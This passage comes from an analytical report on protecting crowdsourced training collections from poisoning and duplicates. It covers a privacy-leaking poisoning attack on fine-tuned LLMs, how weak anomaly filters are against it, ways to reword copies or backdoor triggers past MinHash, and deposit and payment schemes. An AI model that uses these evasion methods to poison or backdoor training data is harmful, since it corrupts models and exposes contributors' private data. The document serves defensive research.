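A grader has much less evidence of poisoning when nothing in the poisoned example is wrong. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, built an attack from harmless exchanges about mathematics and programming, designed to make the finished model reveal questions that other people contributed. Those questions may be private, and a competitor could also put them to the model and train a rival model on the questions and answers.

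In a poisoned example, the user asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the reply is a question that the attacker has also submitted with its answer as an ordinary example. These examples teach the model to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. Once the model is in use, the attacker repeatedly asks it for questions on about 400 topics.

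Furukawa and Oprea normally added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 benign ones, so about 2% of the data was poisoned. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of two datasets. Then they counted how many of the other contributors' questions they could recover almost word for word.

The models leaked some questions even without poison. Qwen2.5-14B leaked 2.38% of the questions in a maths dataset, or about 120. With only 50 poisoned examples, it leaked 8.84%, or about 445. For Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of maths and programming, 50 poisoned examples raised the share leaked from 1.90% to 5.85%. The effect varied a lot between models. With 100 poisoned examples in the second dataset, the share rose from 1.21% to 5.53% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 1.19% to 1.28% for Qwen2.5-7B.

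When a collection keeps conversations with a chatbot it hosts, as WildChat did, an attacker can write only the prompts. This version of the attack was weaker. In the maths dataset, recovery from Qwen2.5-14B rose to 3.49% with 100 poisoned examples of this kind, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both prompts and replies.

Adding honest data didn't make the poison less effective. When Furukawa and Oprea varied the size of the dataset and kept the amount of poison fixed, they recovered a similar share of the questions. The poison also had little effect on how well the models did their normal tasks, so a check based on test accuracy would probably have missed it.

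They then tried to filter out the 100 poisoned examples from the maths dataset. They used three anomaly detectors, called CVDD, DATE and SIK, and gave each one the prompts, the replies or both. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of items. They also had a language model grade each exchange for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. They reported the results using three standard measures:

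precision = poisoned items flagged / all items flagged

recall = poisoned items flagged / all poisoned items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best filter was CVDD applied to the replies, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, which gives an F1 of 0.378. The published rates can be turned back into approximate numbers of items. The researchers removed duplicate texts first, which left about 98 poisoned items for most filters but only five for the detectors that read prompts alone:

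| Filter | Poisoned items flagged | Honest items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, replies | 38 of 98 | 65 | 0.378 |
| CVDD, prompts and replies | 14 of 98 | 89 | 0.139 |
| DATE, prompts | 2 of 5 | 98 | 0.038 |
| Language-model grader, prompts and replies | 4 of 98 | 230 | 0.024 |
| SIK, replies | 2 of 98 | 100 | 0.020 |
| The other five combinations | 0 | about 100 each | 0 |

Even the best filter left about 60 poisoned items in the data, and 50 had been enough to more than triple the leak from Qwen2.5-14B. The language-model grader did no better than chance, flagging about 4.6% of the honest items and 4.1% of the poisoned ones.

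CVDD may have done better on replies because the poisoned replies were questions, while most of the others were solutions. But the same detector found nothing when run on the prompts alone, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which version to trust. The researchers also set the 2% cutoff to match the share of poison, which an operator wouldn't know either. They tested only that cutoff, and a looser one would flag more items and might catch more of the poison.

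F1 scores can't be compared directly between collections with different shares of poison. Suppose Blagoev and colleagues' strictest grader caught 96% of the poison here while still rejecting a quarter of the honest items. It would flag 96 poisoned items and about 1,270 honest ones, for an F1 of 0.13. That is lower than CVDD's F1, although the grader would leave only four poisoned items in the data. The strict grader might be the better choice for a collection with plenty of honest data and no deposits. If deposits were required, contributors would lose them on about 1,270 honest items.

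Repetition was one fairly obvious clue in the poisoned data, because the 100 examples used only five different prompts, each about 20 times. Furukawa and Oprea removed repeated prompts before running the detectors that use only prompts, so those detectors couldn't detect the repetition. Counting identical prompts would have revealed it, although an attacker could respond by rewording each one.

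## Why reject near-duplicates, and how are they found?

Collections reject near-duplicates because contributors can earn refunds or payments for copies that add nothing, and because heavy repetition makes a model worse. Software finds near-duplicates by comparing short codes computed from each text, the texts' word sequences, or estimates of their meaning. The methods that need less computation stop careless copying, but a contributor who rewrites each item can usually get past them. In a deposit scheme, a duplicate filter can also stop people from correcting wrong labels.

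### Collecting refunds with copies

Harris and Waggoner suggest rejecting very similar data because contributors may otherwise seek refunds by sending data the model already predicts correctly. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 1,000 refunded items to hold half of a collection's total. The attacker could send one easy review 1,000 times unless a filter required the reviews to differ. Writing that many different reviews used to take a lot of work, but a language model can now produce them with very little effort, so the filter mainly stops people who don't bother to vary their reviews.

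### What repetition does to a model

Repeating a tenth of the training text can waste a third of the computing power used for training. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained small language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90% of the text was fresh and 10% came from a pool that the model saw repeatedly. They varied the size of the pool but kept the total amount of training fixed, so text in a smaller pool was repeated more often.

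The worst results came from a medium-sized pool of repeated text, which for the largest model was about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times. That model predicted new text no better than one trained without repeats using 67% of the computing power. Prediction error rose by only 1.0 to 4.2% in the worst case for each set of runs, but reducing error even slightly takes a lot of extra training.

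Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity loses some of its ability to generalise when it memorises the repeated text. A tiny pool presumably takes little capacity to memorise, and a very large one is nearly as varied as fresh text. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool, and the most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew.

WildChat's most common template occurred about 200,000 times, far more often than anything in these experiments. But templated conversations share only their opening, so the results may not apply to them.

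A few repeats do much less harm. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens, some by going through a smaller dataset several times. The score on a set of standard tests was 0.550 after one pass, 0.541 after two, 0.532 after five and 0.489 after ten. Doubling the strength of a setting that discourages large weights raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that low-quality text did substantial harm after more than two passes, while high-quality text was useful for up to four. So to protect the model, a filter has to catch the item that arrives hundreds of times, but it can miss an occasional pair.

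### How copies capture payment

When a collection pays for useful data, submitting even one copy can take money from someone else. This can happen when payments are based on the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives an example in which two sellers, A and B, have identical data and each get 1/2 of the payment. If A also sells a copy of her data under another name, her share rises to 2/3 and B's falls to 1/3. This is because shares are averaged over the six orders in which the three items can be added, only the first item in each order earns anything, and one of A's two items comes first in four of them. With nine extra copies, A would get 10/11.

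Something similar happens when the data isn't identical. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, assume diminishing returns, meaning that data helps less when more is already there. They prove that each extra copy then raises the copier's total Shapley payment or leaves it unchanged. As the copies multiply, the payment approaches what the data would be worth if nobody else had contributed.

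Two other rules remove the gain. This table applies them to A and B, with the full value of the data set at 1:

| Payment rule | A and B, before copying | A, after one copy | B, after A's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 each | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value with a similarity penalty | 0.18 each | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.25 |

To calculate the similarity penalty, Agarwal and colleagues score how similar each item is to every other item, from 0 to 1, and add up the scores to get S. They then multiply the item's Shapley value by e^(−S). Before the copying, each seller's data has one identical match, so each seller gets 0.5 × e^(−1), or 0.18. Afterwards, every item has two matches. A's two items together earn 2/3 × e^(−2), or 0.09, so copying has halved her income.

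A milder penalty would also work. If each identical match halves an item's payment, adding c copies multiplies a contributor's income by at most (c + 1)/2^c. This factor is 1 for one copy, 0.75 for two and 0.5 for three, so copying never increases income.

The penalty also applies to honest people. In the table, A and B together receive only 37% of the value before anyone cheats. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous, because no rule can both pay out the full value and remove the gain from copying. If three identical items arrive under three names, nothing shows whether one person sent two of them. Each item must therefore earn the same amount, so paying out the full value gives 2/3 of it to anyone who holds two.

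The Banzhaf value of a person's data is the average amount it would add to each possible group of other contributors. Han and colleagues show that one extra copy leaves the copier's total unchanged and that further copies reduce it, in the same proportions as the halving rule. Nobody has to detect the copies, so the method still works if the copier rewords them. Each reworded copy can earn at most the small amount its changes add to the model.

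Neither rule protects B, however. A's copy reduces B's payment by a third under the Shapley value, by half under the Banzhaf value and by three quarters under the similarity penalty. Both rules remove the profit from copying, but someone could still copy a rival's data to drive the rival out. Under the Banzhaf value, the first copy wouldn't reduce the attacker's own income.

*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes avoiding this by crediting original data before anything derived from it, so that copies can't dilute the original contributor's share. Harris and Waggoner's bounty has a similar effect because it compares each contribution with the model as it stood before. But a blockchain records only who submitted the data first, and that person may not have created it.

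*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) makes each copy cost money instead. Everyone who contributes data must also submit a task for which they want a model, and pay a fee that depends on how much their own model could improve. Someone with three accounts pays three fees, which offset what the copies earn. This might suit hospitals that want to train a shared cancer detector, but it suits strangers who just want to add a few examples less well.

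A dishonest designer could also distort such payments to favour some contributors, without copying anything. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) examines choices the designer has to make, such as how to score groups too small to train a model. In a dataset about credit, that choice alone could raise the median person's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment.

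### Hashes and shared word sequences

The simplest check computes a hash of each new item and compares it with the hashes of earlier items. It is fast and almost never matches texts that differ. But *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) explains that even a small change to the text completely changes an ordinary hash such as MD5. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on 13,197 WildChat prompts, MinHash, a method that tolerates small changes, caught more than five times as many duplicates as exact matching.

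MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two texts have in common. Take the sentence "the plot was slow and the acting was bad". It contains seven overlapping three-word sequences, from "the plot was" to "acting was bad". If someone changes "bad" to "poor", six of the seven stay the same. The two versions contain eight different sequences between them, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75:

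similarity = sequences in both texts / different sequences in either text

This measure is called the Jaccard similarity. Changing "slow" to "dull" instead lowers it to 0.4, because a word in the middle belongs to three sequences. Changing one middle word in a 200-word review lowers it only to 0.97, so short texts are much easier to disguise than long ones.

Comparing every pair directly would take too long, since a million texts make about 500 billion pairs. MinHash reduces the work in four steps:

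1. Convert every word sequence in a text into a number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat this with 100 different hash functions, so that each text has a list of 100 numbers.
3. Divide the list into 20 bands of five numbers.
4. Treat two texts as possible duplicates if all five numbers match in at least one band.

The first step works because the smallest number is equally likely to come from any of the sequences. In the "bad" and "poor" example, six of the eight sequences are in both texts. There is a 6/8 chance that one of those six has the smallest number, in which case both texts keep the same number. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity, J.

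All five numbers in a band match with probability J^5. The chance that at least one of the 20 bands matches is

1 − (1 − J^5)^20

Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 match in a given band about 33% of the time, so the chance that they match in none of the 20 bands is 0.0004. Texts with a similarity of 0.5 match in a given band about 3% of the time, which gives them a 47% chance of matching in at least one of the 20.

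Longer bands make accidental matches rarer but miss more real duplicates. The table compares this example with two arrangements that developers have used. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual collection, uses 14 bands of eight, and *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), about a model for the energy industry, uses 20 bands of 13. The percentages follow from the formula:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 20 bands of 13 |
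|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

Both of these projects then check the possible duplicates again and keep only those with a similarity above 0.8. A collection that used 20 bands of five without a second check would reject far too much. Suppose a new review has a similarity of 0.3 to each of 50 earlier ones, perhaps because they all discuss the same film. If the matches were independent, the new review would have about a 91% chance of accidentally matching at least one of them.

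An open collection also has to compare new items with everything it has already accepted. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that does this for batches of documents. The system stores the bands in sorted files, looks up each new document's bands there, and rejects the document if any band matches. This check is practical for large collections. In a test with 16 bands, the system needed 128 bytes of disk space per document and processed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the bands.

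Whether a borderline document counts as a near-duplicate can depend on the software. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), about an Armenian collection, reports running two MinHash programs on the same 100,000 documents. The programs gave the same keep-or-remove result for 99.2% of the documents, but the second exactly reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's groups of duplicates. The groups that both found had a median similarity of 0.79, while those that only one found had a median of 0.62, below the cutoff of 0.72. Nobody should lose a deposit over a difference like that, so a collection could check for near-duplicates before it takes the deposit and refuse any it finds.

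### Comparing meaning

To find texts that say the same thing in different words, developers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes to represent what a text means. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

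where each 5 is the length of one list, the square root of 3² + 4².

Choosing the cutoff is difficult. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treats scores between 0.75 and 0.95 as possible paraphrases and anything higher as nearly identical. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that matched programming problems from two standard tests. Of the pairs they sampled with scores above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were real duplicates. If a filter rejected everything above that score, 15% to 40% of its rejections would therefore be mistakes.

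A second check by a language model can remove many of these mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find likely matches, then asked a language model whether each pair posed the same problem. They compared its answers with their own on 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent or identical, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of those they didn't consider duplicates. It did less well when one problem was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs in one test.

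Finding near-duplicates with embeddings takes much more computing power than MinHash. Computing the embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. A small collection could still check each new item against its few closest matches.

A fixed cutoff also becomes stricter as a collection grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, computed embeddings for 192 million educational web pages and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The distances shrank steadily at first, but much faster once a sample had more than about 10 million pages. In a collection of machine-written text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size. Text from an honest contributor who arrives late is thus more likely to be close to something already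 in the collection, especially if many others have pasted in chatbot text.

Duplicates in meaning are still worth looking for. Kazdan and colleagues compared how a model's weights would change after training on a document and after training on its translation. The two changes had little in common in small models but were increasingly alike in more capable ones. A translation or paraphrase may therefore add variety for a small model but act almost like a copy for a large one.

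### Rewritten copies and varied poison

MinHash misses almost all paraphrased duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters on pairs of programming problems they had confirmed as duplicates. MinHash with a cutoff of 0.8, combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences, removed 0.09% of the pairs from one test and none from the other. The best single method removed 6.5%, and all the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

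Those duplicates occurred naturally, and some were more loosely related than a paraphrase would be. Even so, a contributor can easily change most of an item's three-word sequences by asking a chatbot to reword it, and there is little reason to think MinHash would do better against deliberate rewriting.

Rewritten items can also have the same effect on a model as exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of the questions from a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points whether they used the original questions or rewritten ones, and it rose on the other half of the test too. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts they could find made hardly any difference.

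Embeddings should catch more rewritten copies, but they won't necessarily catch text that merely comes from the same chatbot. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected came from a chatbot had an average similarity of 0.535, far below the cutoffs of 0.75 or 0.8 that developers use. Scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests a duplicate filter would accept most of those answers.

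Poison doesn't have to be repetitive either. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied "copyright traps", unusual passages that authors can hide in their work to detect later whether a model trained on it. A model remembers a trap better if it sees it several times, but developers' filters remove exact repeats. The researchers therefore put ten slightly different versions of each 100-token trap into a book and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it.

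The researchers measured memorization by how reliably a test could distinguish traps the model was trained on from traps it wasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.87 for ten versions with four tokens changed. With 32 tokens changed, it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get past a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens.

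The experiment tested these traps, not poison, so it doesn't show that a backdoor would survive the same changes. But a backdoor may need even less repetition, because the poisoned items only have to share a trigger and a behaviour. Two 1,000-word documents with only a ten-word trigger in common would share eight of their 1,988 three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.004, so MinHash would almost never match them. An attacker who needs 250 such documents could have a language model write each one separately.

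Filters are also less effective on very common text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compares models trained on a web collection with and without its duplicates. Removing duplicates reduced memorisation of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times, but didn't help with more frequent ones. The paper suggests this is because any filter fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies.

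Duplicate rejection is therefore a good defence against junk but a weak one against poisoning. It stops people from pasting in the same answer repeatedly, but it only forces attackers to vary their items, which now takes little effort.

### When a filter blocks a correction

Rejecting duplicates can also undermine the deposit scheme. Harris and Waggoner expect other contributors to correct a wrong label by submitting the same example with the right one. They don't discuss how this would work with a duplicate filter, but their rules seem to conflict with a filter that ignores labels. Such a filter would reject every correction as a duplicate, and the wrong label would remain.

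If someone submits a hostile film review labelled "favourable", the filter will refuse the same review when an honest contributor later sends it labelled "unfavourable". If the model's prediction differs from the false label when the waiting period ends, other people can still claim the deposit, but the dataset has no correct version of the review. If the prediction matches the false label, the person who submitted it gets a refund. An attacker could exploit this by submitting reviews from a public list with false labels before anyone else submits them.

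The same filter also protects the model. In the earlier perceptron example, two mislabelled copies of a review were needed to change the model's answer. A filter would have refused the second copy, so the review's score would have stayed at −1 and the sender would have lost the deposit. The attacker could get around this by sending a different review that also contains "boring" and "bad", and honest contributors could repair the weights in the same way. Neither can use a substitute when the label belongs to one particular item, such as the answer to a factual question.

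A filter that catches paraphrases is harder to evade, but it worsens the conflict because it also rejects reworded corrections. A single false label then blocks more data from honest contributors.

There are several ways to let corrections through:

| What the collection does with a repeated example | Can people correct a wrong label? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it, whatever its label | No | The first label stands |
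| Rejects it only if the label is also the same | Once | An attacker can wait and have the last word |
| Keeps one copy and counts the labels as votes | Yes | One person can vote from many accounts |
| Asks a reviewer to settle conflicting labels | Yes | Reviewing takes labour, and false objections can delay good data |

Rejecting a repeat only when it has the same label gives an advantage to whoever submits second. If an honest contributor submits an example with the correct label, an attacker can resubmit it with a false one, and nobody can submit the correct label again. With ten possible labels, as for handwritten digits, the attacker could add all nine wrong ones.

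Voting avoids that race because the model would train on one copy of each example, with whichever label has the most votes, so repeated submissions couldn't distort it. To prevent refund farming, only the first submission of an example should add to a contributor's count of refunded items. Each vote would also need a deposit, or one person with many accounts could outvote everyone else for free. Even then, an attacker willing to lose money could win some votes.

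The best compromise is probably to count votes and send only close results to a reviewer. This would work well for film reviews, where most people agree, but would be expensive for material like the WildChat conversations, where people often disagree.

Voting should apply only to exact copies, because near-duplicates can have different correct labels. Inserting "not" into the middle of a 50-word review may reverse the review's meaning, yet the new version still has a similarity of 0.90 to the original. If two near-duplicates have different labels, a person or a language model has to read both to decide whether one is wrong.

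A collection that deletes a bad item must also delete the filter's record of it, or the filter will keep blocking the correct version. Yang and colleagues designed their system to let an operator withdraw a whole dataset from the index. But the index also keeps the bands of later documents rejected as duplicates of earlier batches. If one of those documents was a correction, its bands would block any new copy even after the operator had withdrawn the false original. The operator would have to save rejected corrections and restore them when withdrawing the original.

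## What have simulations of deposit schemes shown?

In simulations, deposit schemes have kept simple models accurate and made crude attackers lose money. The evidence that the deposit itself protected the models is much weaker, because the simulations closest to an open collection were never run without a deposit. Later researchers varied the size of the deposit or the share of attackers, but mostly in systems where people contribute model updates or computing work instead of data.

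### One honest agent and one hostile one

In a short simulation in their 2019 paper, Harris and Waggoner trained a perceptron on 8% of a set of film reviews, then had one honest and one hostile contributor submit the rest. The hostile contributor was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits but submitted about a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit.

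Harris ran a fuller version in 2020, with three tasks. The models had to judge whether a news article was reliable, whether someone wearing a fitness tracker was running or cycling, and whether a film review was favourable. Each model started with 10% of the training data, and the agents submitted the remaining examples once each.

He tried three models on every task. Besides the perceptron, he used naive Bayes, which counts how often each feature (such as a word) occurs with each label, and a nearest centroid classifier, which stores the average example for each label and picks the closest. These were the agents' settings:

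| Setting | Honest agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest deposit it will pay, on average | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong labels | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting | Model's accuracy plus 15 points | 100% |

Under the last setting, the honest agent always submits if the model is at least 85% accurate, but only 75% of the time if accuracy falls to 60%. It also waits if the deposit is too high. When neither low accuracy nor a high deposit delays the honest agent, about one submission in seven is hostile.

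The honest agent made money and the hostile agent lost money with every model on every task. On film reviews, the hostile agent lost most or all of its balance, and all three models stayed accurate. On the fake-news task, the perceptron was the most accurate model and had the widest gap between the two agents. Naive Bayes finished that task slightly more accurate than when Harris trained it on all the data at once.

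The balances moved in nine-day cycles because any part of a lost deposit that neither agent could claim at first stayed in the contract until the final deadline.

### Why the perceptron kept failing and recovering

The fitness task was the exception. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to the 97.0% and 95.1% accuracy they reached when trained on all the data, but the perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply several times before recovering. Harris suggests this happened because correct examples don't reinforce a perceptron if it already classifies them correctly.

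How the models store what they have learned probably matters too. A nearest centroid classifier keeps a running average, so after 5,000 examples of cycling, one more moves the average by only a 5,000th of the difference between them. A perceptron's corrections don't shrink like this, so a false label can do as much damage late in training as at the start. The fitness data also has only nine features, so each bad example can affect most of the model, whereas a film review contains only some of the 1,000 words that the review model uses.

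An honest contributor who asks for a refund during one of these drops in accuracy may lose the deposit. The honest agent also submits less often when accuracy is low, which slows the recovery.

### What each step cost

Harris measured how much computing each step would use on Ethereum, a public blockchain that charges for computation, and converted it to dollars at September 2020 prices. These are the costs for the perceptron:

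| Step | Fake news | Fitness | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the model | $46.20 | $13.39 | $46.07 |
| Add an item that changes the model | $0.39 | $0.34 | $0.50 |
| Claim a refund | $0.21 | $0.20 | $0.22 |
| Claim part of someone else's deposit | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.16 |

An honest contributor to the fake-news model therefore paid about 60 cents in fees to correct the model once and get the deposit back. Adding an item that the perceptron already classified correctly cost less, because the contract didn't have to change any weights, so fees were lowest for the least useful data.

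The perceptron was the cheapest model to set up on every task, but the saving was sometimes tiny. At the same prices, naive Bayes would have cost about $1.70 more for the fitness task, where it avoided the perceptron's repeated failures. For the two text tasks, naive Bayes would have cost about $83, compared with $46 for the perceptron.

### How much did the deposit do?

Neither Microsoft paper reports a run without a deposit, so their results don't show how accurate the models would have been if everyone had submitted for free. With one label in seven flipped, the models might have done fairly well, as the small language model described earlier did with 20% flipped. Other models tolerate flipped labels less well, so only a direct comparison would give the answer.

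The simulations also can't show whether deposits deter attackers, because the hostile agent keeps submitting for as long as it can pay, regardless of its losses. At 100 per deposit, it would run out of money after losing 100 deposits. This tests whether deposits can bankrupt an attacker with a fixed budget, but the main argument for deposits is that people will decide not to send bad data.

The honest agent checks the model's accuracy on a test set before submitting data. Real contributors may not have this advantage, and the scheme was meant to work without a test set. Harris says users could keep their own hidden test sets or rely on an organisation that publishes ratings. Someone without either could keep sending correct data to a corrupted model and lose one deposit after another.

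The honest agent also mislabels only one example in 10,000, so the simulations barely test what happens to people who make honest mistakes.

Each agent stands for a whole group of people, which probably exaggerates the profit from honest work. A single honest agent holds nearly all the refunded items and can claim nearly all of each forfeited deposit. If many people had shared the work, each person's share might not have been worth the fee for claiming it.

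Each example arrived only once, so the simulations don't show what happens when agents send copies to collect extra refunds or resubmit a mislabelled review with the right label. The honest agent could repair the model only by sending other examples. Neither Microsoft paper tests the rejection of near-duplicates.

The hostile agent flipped every label, which is about the easiest kind of poisoning to detect with a mostly accurate model. The hostile agent never tried a backdoor, which the honest agent's accuracy checks would probably have missed.

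### A web-spam scheme that pays for accuracy

Kader, Kang and Seneviratne (2024), in *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism*, combine a deposit with payment for improving the model. A contributor stakes money and submits labelled websites. A program outside the blockchain retrains the model with the new data and measures the change in accuracy:

weight = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / old accuracy

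payment = stake + (weight × stake)

If someone stakes $10 and accuracy rises from 83% to 84%, the weight is 0.012, so the contributor gets back $10.12. The weight shrinks by 10% for each item in the batch that someone has already submitted. If accuracy falls, the contract keeps the stake and the data stays out of the model. This improves on training on data before judging it.

Kader and colleagues tested the scheme on a public dataset of phishing websites, which they divided into a base set, a set for good contributors and a set with flipped labels for bad contributors. The base model was about 83% accurate. Over 50 iterations of submissions, the good contributors' balances rose, and the model became more accurate as it trained on their data. A contributor who kept sending the same good item lost their stake.

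The rise in accuracy is not strong evidence for the scheme, because the rules reject any data that lowers the measured accuracy. The good contributors also had an advantage, since their data "had to perform at a higher accuracy than the base set". As in the Microsoft simulations, nobody changed their behaviour in response to gains or losses.

A more serious problem is that the scheme measures a model's accuracy on data used to train it. According to the published procedure, the program trains the new model on the base set plus the new data, then tests it on the same base set. A model could therefore memorise the base set and score well without getting any better at recognising spam elsewhere.

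This could also cost honest contributors money. Suppose someone submits correctly labelled examples of a new spamming technique, the kind of data a spam filter needs most. The base set contains no such pages, so learning to recognise them doesn't raise the score. If it slightly changes the model's answers on the old pages, the score may fall and the contributor loses the stake. A separate held-out test set would help if someone kept it up to date.

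Kader and colleagues give contradictory rules for repeated items. They write that repeated data earns no reward and that someone who keeps submitting the same item loses the stake, but their formula doesn't do this. Multiplying a positive weight by 0.9 can't make it negative, so in the example above, a repeated item would still return $10.11. If the repeat didn't change accuracy, the weight would be zero and the formula would return exactly $10. Elsewhere, they divide the weight by three if the same domain arrives three times, which would also return the stake. The loss in their simulation must come from some additional rule.

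Even if the contract applied that rule, it would catch only items it had on record. The paper describes no check for near-duplicates, so a spammer could presumably register a slightly different domain and submit that.

The rewards are also very small. If the model is updated after every accepted batch, accuracy can rise only from 83% to 100%, however many people contribute. With $10 stakes, the bonuses would total about $2. Kader and colleagues say future studies should try different stakes, more varied data and real deployments, and look for ways to prevent collusion.

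### Does a larger deposit protect the model better?

The size of the deposit probably makes little difference, according to an experiment by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*. They studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own private data and send in the resulting changes. They gave each of 50 participants 64 tokens and varied the required stake from 2 to 32 tokens.

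In each round, five participants propose changes, and the other 45 test the combined result on their own data and vote on it. If most voters find that it makes the model clearly worse, the system discards it and all five proposers lose their stakes. Voters in the minority lose theirs too. Anyone who can no longer pay a stake has to leave.

The hostile participants trained on wrong labels. The researchers varied their share from 10% to 40% on two tasks, predicting loan defaults and finding diseases in chest X-rays. A score of 1 is perfect:

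| Hostile share | Loans, no defence | Loans, votes and stakes | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, votes and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The defence made a big difference with 30% or 40% hostile participants, but almost none with 10%. In Harris's simulations, roughly one submission in seven was hostile, which may have been too few to show whether a defence was needed.

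The size of the stake hardly affected the final accuracy. Larger stakes removed hostile participants sooner, but when many participants were hostile, larger stakes also removed honest ones, because all five proposers lose their stakes when a proposal is rejected. At the start, an honest proposer has a 36% chance of being grouped with at least one attacker if 10% of participants are hostile, and an 89% chance if 40% are. With a stake of 32 tokens, two rejected proposals could use up an honest participant's entire balance.

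Dong and colleagues didn't test voting without stakes. A stake of 2 worked about as well as a stake of 32, so most of the protection may have come from the votes keeping bad changes out of the model.

The voters were also unrealistically honest. In the main experiments, hostile participants sent harmful changes but voted truthfully, even against their own side. Dong and colleagues justify this with a proof that dishonest voting loses about 0.31 of a stake on average. But they treat every possible share of attackers among the voters as equally likely. Someone who knows they control 60% of the votes gains two thirds of a stake for each dishonest vote. They also assume attackers are always a minority, which an open collection can't guarantee against a Sybil attack.

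A stake can be more effective if it also determines how much influence a participant has. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to updates from participants with larger stakes. It halves a participant's stake if they fail to prove that they did the computation correctly, and increases it slightly after each accepted update. In a test with 15 participants, 15% of them hostile and another 15% lazy, the model reached 97% accuracy, compared with 91% when all updates counted equally. In another test, the figures were about 88% and 72%. These comparisons measure the effect of the weighting, but not whether the fear of losing money changed anyone's behaviour.

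### Deposits for other kinds of failure

Some recent schemes use deposits only to make people deliver what they promised. In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), participants in federated learning lose their deposits if they don't send an update, or send one that nobody can retrieve or use. Someone who sends a poisoned update in the right format gets the deposit back. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that this isn't a complete defence against poisoning.

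In simulations with 50 participants, the model's accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point when up to half of the updates were made to fail. This is reassuring about participants who drop out, but not about harmful updates that get into the model, because the system left out the failed updates. The simulations did not vary the size of the deposit.

Their measurements suggest that keeping such records on a blockchain hasn't become much more efficient. With 200 participants, each contribution used about 301,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. The perceptron contracts in Harris used between 227,000 and 333,000 to add an item and update the model, whereas the newer system stores only a reference to each update and does the training elsewhere.

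*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) simulates its scheme with an adjustable share of malicious participants. The simulation draws the value of each contribution from a random distribution instead of training a model, so it can test how the scheme divides rewards but not whether the scheme keeps a model accurate.

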